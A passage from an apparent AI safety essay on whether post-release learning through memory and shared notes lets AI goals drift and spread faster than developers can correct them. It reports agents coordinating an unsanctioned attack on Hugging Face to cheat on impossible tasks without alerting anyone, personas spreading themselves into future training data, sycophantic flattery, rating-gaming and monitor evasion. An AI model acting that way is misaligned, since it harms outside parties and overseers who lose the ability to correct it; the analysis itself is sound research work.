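The reply is that deployment gives an agent more reason to think ahead. A training exercise has no later effects, but an agent working on a real project may return to the same project after its next update. If it cares about the project, it has a reason to resist changes that would make it work differently. The critic accepted that long-term thinking is more natural after release but still expected text memories to be fairly benign.

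Notes from ordinary bug fixing made Shao and colleagues' coding agent much less likely to refuse malware requests, which is some evidence against the critic's confidence in fixed weights. But refusing less often is very different from pursuing a plan across sessions, and nobody has shown that ordinary notes make an agent do that.

The goal would also have to spread before anyone noticed. Anthropic argues in its risk report on Claude Mythos that bypassing its monitoring would take more care and strategic competence than the model usually shows. Mallen largely agrees, but expects this barrier to disappear soon. He adds that a lack of past attempts would be only weak reassurance, because a misaligned instance might not try until it had a good opportunity. This is a fair point, but it makes his theory hard to check by watching ordinary use, so a developer would have to create such opportunities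 on purpose and see what the model does.

### Grok's "MechaHitler" posts

For a time in July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, often called itself MechaHitler. Mallen cites this as a case of a stray character trait spreading over the internet during deployment. On this account, Grok could read posts from one conversation during others.

That is plausible, but he doesn't break down the causes. A change to the instructions that all instances share could produce similar posts, and so could users who had seen the name and asked Grok about it. Separating these causes would require comparing instances that had read the earlier posts with instances that hadn't. Even if Mallen is right, the episode shows only that a name and a manner of speaking spread, not that any instance was trying to influence the others.

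### Personas that users copied

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes a kind of spread in which people did the copying. Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. Mainly from April 2025 onwards, many users reported that a persona had "awakened" in ChatGPT. These personas wrote at length about spirals and their own consciousness, and users posted the texts for them.

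Some users shared "seeds", short prompts designed to produce a similar persona in another chat. Others made "spores", records that let a particular persona continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time. Users also moved personas to other companies' models, often at the persona's suggestion. Many of the manifestos they posted were explicitly meant to reach the training data of future models. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of these personas went on to a project of this kind.

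The seeds are good evidence that a short text can carry a recognisable character to another instance without changing any weights. But copying explains only part of the pattern. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, and one of her reasons is that users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts. The vast majority of the cases she found started with GPT-4o, so much of the resemblance probably came from that model's tendencies, which its training had shaped. The phenomenon also declined in August 2025, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, although the company restored the model within days and new cases continued to appear. If the retirement caused the decline, the developer's control over releases still had a large effect.

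It is unclear whether the personas were trying to spread. Lopez thinks they most likely stumbled on behaviour that got them copied, though she takes the possibility of deliberate action seriously. A commenter on her post puts more weight on the users' beliefs, since people who think they are helping a conscious being have an obvious reason to post strange texts for it. Lopez replies that the personas also gave users an inflated sense of their own importance. The two explanations are compatible, and in both the spread depends on people choosing to take part. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up, notes that the comparison with parasites has so far been mostly descriptive and considers what predictions follow from it.

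*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* finds some support for Mallen's argument in Lopez's cases, because the personas that tried to influence other models' training data valued their own survival or replication. However, Lopez was looking for personas that spread. Testing Mallen's argument would require knowing how many equally self-interested personas never spread beyond their first chat, which her cases can't show.

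### The OpenAI agents' message board

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. In the process they discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared internal system.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two investigators to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

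The agents used the board to share findings and tools, ask for help and assign work. What they learned could outlast any one agent: the agent that founded the board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. METR believes the group reached some results that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

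Most of this looks like shared information and coordination. The agents on impossible tasks already shared the aim of getting a passing score before they met. METR used a model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Of the 100 agents, 97 were interested in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Agents could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

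There are also signs that contact changed how the agents behaved. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Other agents, sometimes under pressure, ran experiments for the group's benefit that could ruin their own attempts. Some of them had already concluded that their chances of success were close to zero, so they were giving up less than it seems.

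Restraint could also spread through the board. One agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea.

The willingness to cooperate may have come from training. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. The board's history also suggests that training played a role. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July, yet agents in new runs set up two more on 8 July, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. Since they didn't learn the idea from surviving messages, the tendency to create such channels was probably already in the weights. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research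 model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the incident is better evidence about oversight inside a company than about products.

A better test would give the same agents the same impossible tasks but no way to communicate. If few of them attacked an outside company, that would show that the board had changed their behaviour, though not necessarily their goals.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that another jump in scale, cooperation and ambition could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. A commenter proposes a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. This fits well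 with the agents' interest in the scoring program, but less well with the help that many gave when they had nothing to gain for their own tasks.

This evidence favours the critic in the Alignment Forum discussion. The behaviour that spread was cheating, as the critic had predicted for the near term, and there is no clear sign that one agent converted another to a long-term goal. But the agents found a channel by themselves, which makes one part of Mallen's argument more credible.

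### How far separation and readable text help

One reason to doubt a dangerous spread is that current models are bad at hiding what they do. METR found that agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. Cotra thinks they could easily have done more if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Poor concealment also didn't stop the agents from communicating. Their heavy traffic had caused an outage on 4 July and prompted a security investigation, but the new board still operated for days afterwards. None of the agents alerted a person, and METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

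Readable text helps only if someone can read and understand it all. The messages were in a shorthand that was hard to follow without context, and many transcripts were millions of tokens long. METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the agents, and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits over six days. The investigators found its analysis unreliable and worried that it was too charitable to the agents. A developer that relies on reading shared notes would face the same problem continuously.

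Keeping memories separate limits the spread of learned behaviour more in consumer products than among agents inside a company. A note in one customer's memory has no direct route into another's, so it can spread mainly through the public web or users who copy text by hand. Agents inside a company usually need to share code and tools, so the company can't separate them as completely. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, but they still shared one system.

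## Whether learning after release outpaces developers' updates

The claim that released systems learn faster than developers can update them rests largely on an analogy with human history. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but no farms, writing or rockets. Those came mostly from learning, not genetic change. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, expects a similar change in AI, which he calls the sharp left turn. A system's abilities would suddenly extend to many new fields, but the training that made it behave well would not keep up, partly because experience corrects false beliefs but not bad goals.

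Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, agrees that humans made such a jump but argues that it had a specific cause, which AI development doesn't share.

### How culture overtook genes

Pope starts with how often a brain learns. If it makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the total for one person is

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

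or about 1.2 billion in Pope's rounding. Natural selection adjusts the genes once in the same period. Most of what people learn dies with them, so Pope assumes that only one part in 10,000 reaches the next generation through culture. That still leaves about 120,000 updates for each genetic one, and he concludes that culture moves roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

The inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats a brain update and a round of natural selection as equal, though Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more. The result also depends directly on the share of learning that is passed on. At one part in a billion, culture would be barely faster than genes. On Pope's account, brains had been learning quickly for a very long time, but what they learned was lost at death, and the jump came when some of it began to be passed on.

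AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, he argues. They put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the results in its weights. Each new model does start from scratch, but it also uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old model's share would add comparatively little. Pope therefore sees no hidden reserve that could suddenly speed up progress a billionfold. To repeat what happened to humans, he writes, a developer would have to do three things:

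1. Deliberately create a learner inside the system whose own objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give that inner learner billions of times more optimisation power than the process that trains it.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from that process.

Learning in released products fits this list only in part. Training does produce a learner inside the model, which can learn from its context while its weights stay fixed. But developers didn't originally set out to build that learner, and post-training gives it habits about whose instructions to follow. Some memory systems come closer to Pope's description, because they favour whatever scored well. The refund agent's score measured customer satisfaction, which is not the same as good service.

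To test the second condition, Pope suggests looking for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the main training process does. A model with frozen weights has no such part. A looser count, of agents' decisions per release instead of parameter updates, gives a similar ratio. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring analysed over a billion decisions by its internal agents in August 2026, and at that rate agents would make about two billion in a two-month gap between releases. But nothing from most of those decisions is kept after the session ends, and a new release comes from a very long training run, whereas a generation of natural selection counts as one step.

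The third condition doesn't hold at Anthropic, at least for actions. The company has said publicly that a monitor checks every action by these agents before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000, and evolution had no equivalent check. But checking an agent's actions is different from checking what it learns, and an agent could keep a bad lesson in its notes for weeks before acting on it.

Pope was writing mainly about training. A released model without memory is much like the animals in his story, since it loses what it learns when the session ends. Persistent memory and shared notes let it keep and pass on what it learns, as culture did for people. Whether that leads to a jump in capability depends on how much useful learning is lost in current products, which can't be determined from Pope's argument about training.

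### Objections to Pope's account

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) objects to all three conditions. He argues that the outcome doesn't depend on whether anyone created the inner learner deliberately. He also argues that the inner learner doesn't need a billions-fold advantage, as long as it is better at the things that matter, and that the outer process can supervise it and still lose control if the supervision isn't effective enough.

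Mowshowitz's example is human reproduction. A culture whose members have no children tends to stay small, as celibate religious orders did, so natural selection limits what cultures can become. He thinks selection did this much better when culture changed slowly. Now a culture can change a lot within one lifetime, and many people live in cultures that are bad at reproducing. For released AI, whether corrections arrive before the learning has gone too far is a more useful standard than a billionfold ratio, because an overseer who corrects a fast learner in time can stay in control of it.

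He also thinks it can't be right to ignore evolution altogether. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would expect slower change from AI too, so the jump that did happen must count for something. Pope replied in terms of probability. Call G the hypothesis that some general feature of learning systems causes sudden jumps. The human jump supports G only if it was more likely with G than without it. Pope thinks that culture made the jump nearly certain either way, so

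P(jump | G) / P(jump | not G) ≈ 1

and the odds on G stay where they were.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone understands the jump well enough to say this. Many species pass on what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. In two areas of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when a monkey acts and when it watches another monkey do the same thing, so they seem to support imitation. If learning could already pass between generations, gaining that ability can't fully explain the jump. Kulveit suggests that culture became a separate search process, which ran across many brains at once, continued after they died and led to discoveries such as fire, language and trade.

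A commenter answered that without language, none of these channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit took that as support for his view, since language is the kind of invention that can arrive suddenly and make many others possible. Both could be partly right. But if there is real doubt about the mechanism, Pope's ratio isn't exactly one. If the jump had only a 50% chance without G, the ratio is 2, and someone who had given G a 20% chance should raise it to 33%. Human history would then be weak evidence for a jump in AI, stronger than Pope allows but much weaker than Soares needs.

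Pope does accept that AI progress could speed up sharply in other ways, if AI systems took over AI research or gathered new training data for themselves. He considers the second riskier, because a model that keeps choosing its own data could drift away from human values. But he expects a smaller jump than the one humans made, and thinks researchers can study both processes in current systems first. Mowshowitz replies that both closely resemble people working out how to teach other people. If many copies of an AI researcher could work at machine speed, he sees no reason development wouldn't become many times faster.

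### What learning needs besides speed

Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) argues that Pope has described only part of what progress requires. Byrnes says progress requires generation of new ideas, selection of the good ones, and open-ended accumulation, in which later ideas build on the selected ones without any fixed limit. Language models can absorb and produce ideas in great quantities, but that covers only generation.

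His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, improved at chess in a similar way, by playing against itself in games where the rules determined which side had won. In mathematics, software can check whether a formal proof is correct. Law, business and military strategy have no such checker, so progress there depends much more on people judging which ideas make sense, a skill they can improve with practice.

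Pope expects a shortage of new data to limit how far an AI can improve itself. Byrnes thinks judgment matters at least as much, because it is needed to choose worthwhile experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. If Byrnes is right, the hours an agent has worked are a poor guide to what it has learned.

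When Byrnes wrote this, he thought publicly available models didn't have all three ingredients to any significant degree. A model might notice a mistake during a conversation, but it couldn't remove the mistake from its permanent knowledge. Memory systems have since made that partly possible, and ChatGPT's memory now revises old entries. But when GPT-5.4 kept rewriting its notes on visual puzzles, it generated and accumulated notes but selected them so poorly that they made its performance worse.

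In formal mathematics, agents may already have all three ingredients within a single project. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports Anthropic's claim that 1,000 agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, with very little human help. Formalising a proof means writing it so that software can check each step, and other agents can use every step that passes. The finished proof preserves the agents' work, but the model's own mathematical ability stays the same unless someone trains a later version on the result.

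Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. He prefers a story in which a designer builds humans, leaves them alone for 100,000 years and returns to find them doing things she never expected. He concedes that AI developers can check on their systems much more often, and that this makes a big difference.

### How quickly OpenAI corrected GPT-4o

OpenAI had to correct a model quickly in April 2025, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timetable. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

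OpenAI watched how people used the ChatGPT update for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. Free users got it back overnight, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected paying users to have it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

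The episode lasted about five days, and more than half of that time passed before OpenAI started to correct the problem. Some expert testers had said before release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because it did well on automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI later suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

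This fault came from training, so it is evidence of how fast a developer can react, not of how fast a product learns. It was also unusually easy to find and undo, because every user had the same new model, many complained, and the old weights were still available. A fault stored in one customer's memory might produce no complaints, and restoring earlier weights wouldn't remove it. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

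### The wait for a new version

If no earlier version is free of the fault, the developer has to train a new one. Claude Fable 5 had been out for 84 days when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed 69 days later, on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements* page. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks, without changing its name.

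These gaps between releases don't show how long a model takes to train, since a company can work on several at once. New versions also don't always fix every known fault. New facts can take longer to arrive than new versions do. Fable 5.2 had a June cutoff, so it missed everything that happened in July, even though two other versions, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, came out before it in September.

Development seems to be getting faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was building its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a finding from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret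 much of it.

Some of the speed presumably comes from the models themselves. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. This makes it harder to judge whether learning outpaces correction, because agents also help build the versions that correct them. But a company can use faster development to make more capable models without fixing old faults any sooner. Mint reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety work.

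Developers can change the software around a model much more often than the model itself. According to the Claude Help Center's *Release notes*, people who choose the "Latest" channel of Claude's desktop app get a new version about once a day. The default channel gets updates less often, after more testing.

| Change | Typical time | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in the context changes behaviour | Seconds to minutes | Estimate; a few examples can change the very next answer |
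| The system writes a memory | During the conversation, or later in the background | Claude's and ChatGPT's memory features |
| The developer ships an online update | About 2 to 5 hours | Cursor's two systems |
| The developer edits the system prompt | Hours | GPT-4o, once OpenAI had recognised the fault |
| The developer updates the surrounding software | About a day | The "Latest" channel of Claude's desktop app |
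| The developer rolls back a release | About 24 hours, after several days to notice the fault | GPT-4o |
| A successor appears | 60 to 84 days | Three gaps between Claude models in 2026 |

Every correction in the table is slower than learning from context or writing a memory. This hardly matters for a single conversation, because what the model learned disappears when the conversation ends. It matters more for memory, where the relevant correction is to delete or filter entries, which can be done without waiting for a successor model. Delays are longest when the fault lies in how the model uses its memory, such as a tendency to treat a remark about someone's private life as an instruction. Changing the prompt can reduce such faults, but a full repair might need new training.

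The table also leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem. OpenAI took two or three days to notice a fault that affected all of ChatGPT's users. Cursor's five-hour cycle covers a planned update and doesn't include the time it took someone to notice that its coding agent was asking questions to avoid risky edits.

### Thirty thousand agents for sixty days

Many instances learn at the same time, so the duration of each change is only part of the comparison. Anthropic disclosed the scale of its internal use in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Mint gives the figure as about 30,000 agents at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. If that number stayed constant for the 60 days between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the total would be

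30,000 × 60 = 1.8 million agent-days ≈ 4,900 agent-years

An agent-year here means a year of running time, day and night. The figure leaves out Anthropic's other platforms and all of its customers.

The figure of 4,900 years is an upper limit on Claude's experience between releases, and most of that experience teaches nothing that lasts. An agent may spend hours waiting for a program to finish or doing something it already does well. If it discovers something, the discovery has to get into a note, a shared file or a saved script, and another agent has to find it and use it correctly.

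The table below shows how much this matters if, as Pope guesses, one part in 10,000 survives. It compares agents that keep separate notes with agents that share one store, and assumes that the same 30,000 agents run for all 60 days.

| Share of experience retained | Available to each agent with separate notes | Available to each agent with a shared store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 14 hours | 18,000 agent-days, or about 49 agent-years |
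| 1 in 10,000 | 9 minutes | 180 agent-days |
| None | Nothing | Nothing |

With the same retention, the result is either nine minutes or half a year, depending on sharing. Retention matters just as much, since raising it from one part in 10,000 to one in 100 multiplies either result by a hundred. Nobody has published a measurement of retention or sharing for a real product, so these rows are illustrations.

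The figures in the shared column are also too high, because many agents learn the same thing. If each lesson turned up a hundred times, the 180 agent-days would contain fewer than two days of distinct lessons. Byrnes's point about selection applies here too, because bad lessons enter the store along with good ones, and a store that keeps everything its agents believed might be worse than no store.

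One experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of what agents can achieve by pooling their findings when it is easy to tell which ideas work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings in a common forum. The problem came with a score that showed which ideas worked. Over a combined 800 hours, the agents closed 97% of the gap between a starting score and a target, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. However, the agents probably had about ten times as many working hours, and the experiment as described has no comparison group of nine agents that couldn't share, so the forum's contribution is unknown.

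The number of learners may matter in another way. A commenter on Pope's essay points out that humans went through at least two jumps, and that the second began with farming, long after people could pass on what they learned. The commenter suspects that something new happens once enough capable learners live together. This is speculative for AI, though the OpenAI agents with their message board may be an early example.

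The same channels can spread a bad habit before a new release corrects it. Suppose ten agents on the Anthropic platform pick one up from shared notes, and the number doubles every five days (an invented rate). After five days, which is how long OpenAI took to deal with GPT-4o, 20 agents have the habit. After 58 days, two days before the successor arrives, nearly all 30,000 do. The example shows why the length of the update cycle matters much more for learning that spreads than for learning that stays with one agent, where a delay twelve times as long does roughly twelve times the harm. A quick response would be most useful in the shared notes, because clearing them on day five would take little work compared with retraining the model.

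### Fast learning in a small space

Models learn quickly from context, but the context window limits how much they can learn this way. If the 1.8 million agent-days had to fit into Fable 5.2's million-token window, each day of one agent's work would get about half a token. A memory store can be much larger, but the model can still read at most one window of it at a time, and retrieval may miss the part it needs.

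A model's weights hold far more than its context window. A training run on ten trillion tokens, a plausible size for a recent model, would use enough text to fill ten million windows of a million tokens each. The weights don't keep all of that text, and there is no agreed figure for how much they keep. But they clearly contain working knowledge of many languages, sciences and programming tools, all of which the model can use without looking anything up. Byrnes thinks a model can accumulate far less within a context window than through weight updates. In an earlier exchange with Pope and others, he compared learning within a context window to a person trying to understand chemistry from scratch in ten minutes. He thinks no lesson could be good enough, and that having many copies of the person work together wouldn't help.

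The reply in that exchange was that developers can usually turn what a model works out in its context into training data easily. SEAL did this on a small scale by training a model on study notes it had written itself. If the training is part of a normal release, what the model learned gains the capacity of the weights but has to wait for the next update, when the developer can test the result. A product that trained on its own work every night would have the same capacity without the long wait, but its developer would have only hours to test each update.

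The small context window therefore limits how much new skill or knowledge a system can build up between versions. It limits changes in conduct much less, because a short text can bring out something the model already learned in training. Kulveit makes a similar point about culture with an invented example in which 128 bits of exactly the right information let an early human cast a spell, so that the capacity of the channel is almost irrelevant. The short "seeds" that Reddit users shared could bring out a whole persona, and in the inbox experiment, losing a single instruction was sometimes enough to make the agent start deleting emails.

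## Whether later learning changes goals or only beliefs and skills

An agent that deletes emails after losing an instruction has lost information rather than acquired the goal of emptying the inbox, and repeating the instruction makes it less likely to delete anything. But a lost instruction, a false belief, a new habit and a new goal can all lead to the same action. These causes have to be distinguished before judging the third premise, that what a released system acquires can include goals.

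### Tests for beliefs, skills and goals

A goal here means an outcome that a system brings about by different means in different circumstances. For example, a service agent might offer refunds, discounts or flattery, depending on which will raise the customer's rating. A disposition is a simpler tendency to act in a particular way, such as offering every customer a refund. Both definitions concern only conduct, so they apply whether or not the system has anything like a wish.

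One test is to correct a mistaken belief and see whether the behavior changes back. Suppose a shop's AI assistant stops recommending a heater because it has read that the maker recalled it. If it recommends the heater again after learning that the recall was for a different heater, only its beliefs had changed.

Another test is to give the agent an unrelated task. An agent uses a skill when a task calls for it, for whatever purpose the user has, so one that has learned to write persuasive letters can argue for or against a new road. But a goal can affect any task that offers a chance to advance it. An agent with the goal of getting the road built might slip an argument for it into a school newsletter.

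The remaining test is a reset, in which the tester starts a new session, first with the system's memory and then without it. If the changed behavior persists with the memory but disappears without it, it depended on what was stored there. If it persists in both sessions, the change is in the weights. A reset shows how long a change will last, but not whether it is a change in the model's goals or only in its beliefs and skills. A fact learned through fine-tuning, for example, changes only what the model believes, but it survives every reset.

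These tests can mislead. Rudeness also carries over to unrelated tasks, so carryover alone doesn't show that the system has a new goal. A tester who suspects one should block the system's usual method and see whether it finds another way to reach the same result. Correcting a fact can reveal whether a mistaken belief caused the behavior only if the system believes the correction.

### The same goal with a new belief

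Suppose a lender uses an assistant to tell customers about a loan. Post-training gave the assistant the goal of helping people. Offering the loan is worth +1 to a customer if the loan is sound and −4 if it has hidden charges, and saying nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the loan has hidden charges, the expected value of offering it is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4) = 1 − 5p

The assistant should offer the loan whenever p is below 0.2. At release it estimates p at 0.05, so offering is worth 0.75 and it offers the loan, as the lender wants. Over the next few months it saves notes on customers' complaints, and its estimate of p rises to 0.5. Offering the loan is now worth −1.5, so the assistant starts steering people away from it. Its conduct has reversed even though its goal, represented by the values +1 and −4, has not changed.

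Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, made the general argument in a 2025 LessWrong post, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, that an agent with persistent memory accumulates new beliefs, which can change its alignment in effect even if its underlying values stay the same. A tester who checked before release whether the lender's assistant cared about customers would have correctly found that it did.

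By the first test, the assistant has changed only its beliefs. Suppose an outside auditor clears the loan, and the auditor is ten times as likely to clear a loan without hidden charges as one with them. The odds of hidden charges fall from 1:1 to 1:10, p drops to about 0.09, and the assistant offers the loan again. But if the lender denies the charges, the assistant may reason that a dishonest lender would be just as likely to deny them, so p stays at 0.5. A belief can be almost as hard to reverse as a goal if it makes a system distrust the people who would correct it.

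The belief might also be true, and then many developers would be glad that customers got a warning. But the behavior is hard to oversee, because the assistant acts on evidence nobody else has checked and the lender sees only that it has stopped following instructions.

Experiments support parts of this chain. Reading long texts changed models' political answers in Geng and colleagues' tests, and accurate memories about a user changed how agents did unrelated work. Those experiments did not follow an agent that came to distrust its operator through ordinary use.

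### Whether experience corrects a wrong goal

Herd's argument involves no change to the goal. Soares, who predicts the sharp left turn, and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that the goal itself is likely to be wrong and that experience won't fix it. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes's review of the debate, quotes both. When a belief is wrong, Yudkowsky writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". For example, an engineer who overestimates a beam's strength sees the bridge sag. Experience doesn't correct a wrong goal in this way, because many different goals fit the same good behaviour in training and an agent can hold any of them without contradicting itself.

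For example, one agent might have the goal of helping customers, and another the goal of getting high ratings from them. If helpful answers always got the highest ratings in training, both agents would have behaved identically and received identical rewards, so no update could have favoured one goal over the other. After release, both correctly learn that flattery raises ratings. The second agent starts to flatter customers, while the first has no reason to. The second agent gets no evidence that its goal is wrong, because flattery achieves that goal.

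The example also shows that the argument is weakest when a wrong goal causes harm that somebody notices, because people who object can change a released system. Cursor's engineers saw that their coding agent was asking questions to avoid risky edits, and they changed the reward. The asymmetry matters most when bad conduct pleases the people giving feedback, or when they can't see it.

Byrnes tells a story that shows how a change in knowledge can expose a flaw in a goal. A designer named Ev wants her humans to be good at passing on their genes. She can't make them want that directly, so she gives them drives that lead to it, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and they do well. When she returns today, they have ice cream, video games and contraception, and they take drugs to suppress the appetite she designed. Hardly anyone cares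 about passing on genes for its own sake. If they did, men would spend their life savings on the chance to be sperm donors.

Most of what surprises Ev would count as a change of belief or skill under the tests above. People liked sugar then and like it now, but they have since learned to make ice cream. The missing goal was absent from the start, but its absence mattered little until people could remake their surroundings. The appetite drugs are different because people who take them are changing a drive they disagree with.

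Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace argue roughly that humans have done well by Ev's standards, because they haven't gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. Byrnes replies that there is no fact about what Ev would think. She might have cared about DNA in particular or about any genetic material, and either aim would have led her to build the same people. Developers are in a similar position when a system meets a situation they never considered, because they may not have had a preference for it to violate.

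### The case that values are easier to learn

Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope reach the opposite conclusion. As Byrnes summarizes their case, working out what people want is usually much easier than working out how to achieve it. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for instance, but he knows he is against making one. An AI that has learned people's preferences therefore has guidance about things that nobody, including the AI, can do yet. If it is unsure, it can ask someone or choose a cautious option.

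A commenter on Byrnes's post adds that language models start with far better information about human values than Ev gave her humans, who had hunger and pain. The models' training data includes court judgments, philosophy and millions of accounts of how people felt about what others did to them.

This is a good argument that a model will know what people want, but a weaker one that it will act on that knowledge, because the agent that wants high ratings may understand customers' interests perfectly well. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree about the second point. If an AI robustly wants to be helpful, that motive can guide it in a wide range of new situations, but the pessimists doubt that the motive would stay robust while the AI keeps generating new ideas and options for itself.

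He considers several reasons for hope. People could stay involved at every step and explain their preferences as new options appear, which is how most people use language models now, but he expects this to stop once AI can make open-ended progress alone. Developers might also aim a system's motivation directly at a concept such as helpfulness, which Ev could not do. He doesn't rule this out, but he points out that no precedent shows how such a motive would hold up, and he leans towards pessimism.

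### How reflection could rewrite values

A system might also change its goals by thinking about them. AI researcher Richard Ngo calls one such process value systematization. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes it as an agent coming to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's main example is people who become utilitarians. They start with the same moral intuitions as everyone else, then come to care mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where the intuitions gave none.

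An assistant might begin with four values: tell the truth, keep confidences, ask before acting, and discourage self-harm. On reflection, it notices that the first three respect people's choices, and it adopts respect for choices as the value behind them. Discouraging self-harm then seems inconsistent with that value, so the assistant drops it. Each step could look reasonable to a person who would be horrified by the result. This kind of reflection has led people to care about animals, but in an extreme form it could lead someone to favour killing everyone to end suffering.

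The essay describes four things that could start an agent reflecting on its goals:

- Its goals conflict. If helping a user would require a lie, the agent has to rank helpfulness against honesty, and it may keep the ranking.
- The developer asks for it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that describes the character it wants the model to have, expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its values after careful reflection.
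- Human preferences give no clear answer. An agent working in a new field may have to reason about what people would want if they had considered the matter.
- Its picture of the world changes. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity consists of nothing beyond psychological continuity, and inferred that people shouldn't care greatly about their own future while ignoring other people's. An AI that valued conscious welfare might similarly have to reconsider if it came to think that consciousness doesn't exist.

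An agent that saves conclusions about its values can start its next session from the revised values, revise them again, and pass them on if it shares its memory with other agents. This would be a full change of goals, since it would affect unrelated tasks and correcting a fact might not undo it. But as long as the conclusions are stored as text, someone could read or delete them.

The paper reports that several other researchers disagree with its view of how likely value systematization is in AI agents. An agent could reflect on how to reach its goals without asking whether they are worth reaching, and good character training might give it values that survive reflection. The paper answers that questioning a subgoal is often part of good planning, so any capable agent would have the habit of questioning goals. Whether the habit would extend to the agent's highest goals is less clear, as the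 paper acknowledges. Its evidence consists of arguments and human examples, so value systematization in AI agents remains a prediction.

Not all such change would be bad. Byrnes mentions the option, which he calls a cop-out, of giving AI humanlike social and moral drives and then accepting whatever it comes to want after learning and reflection. People already treat the next generation this way. But a developer that did this would be giving up on controlling the outcome, and Byrnes doesn't think current training produces suitable drives by default.

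### Agents that drift from an assigned goal

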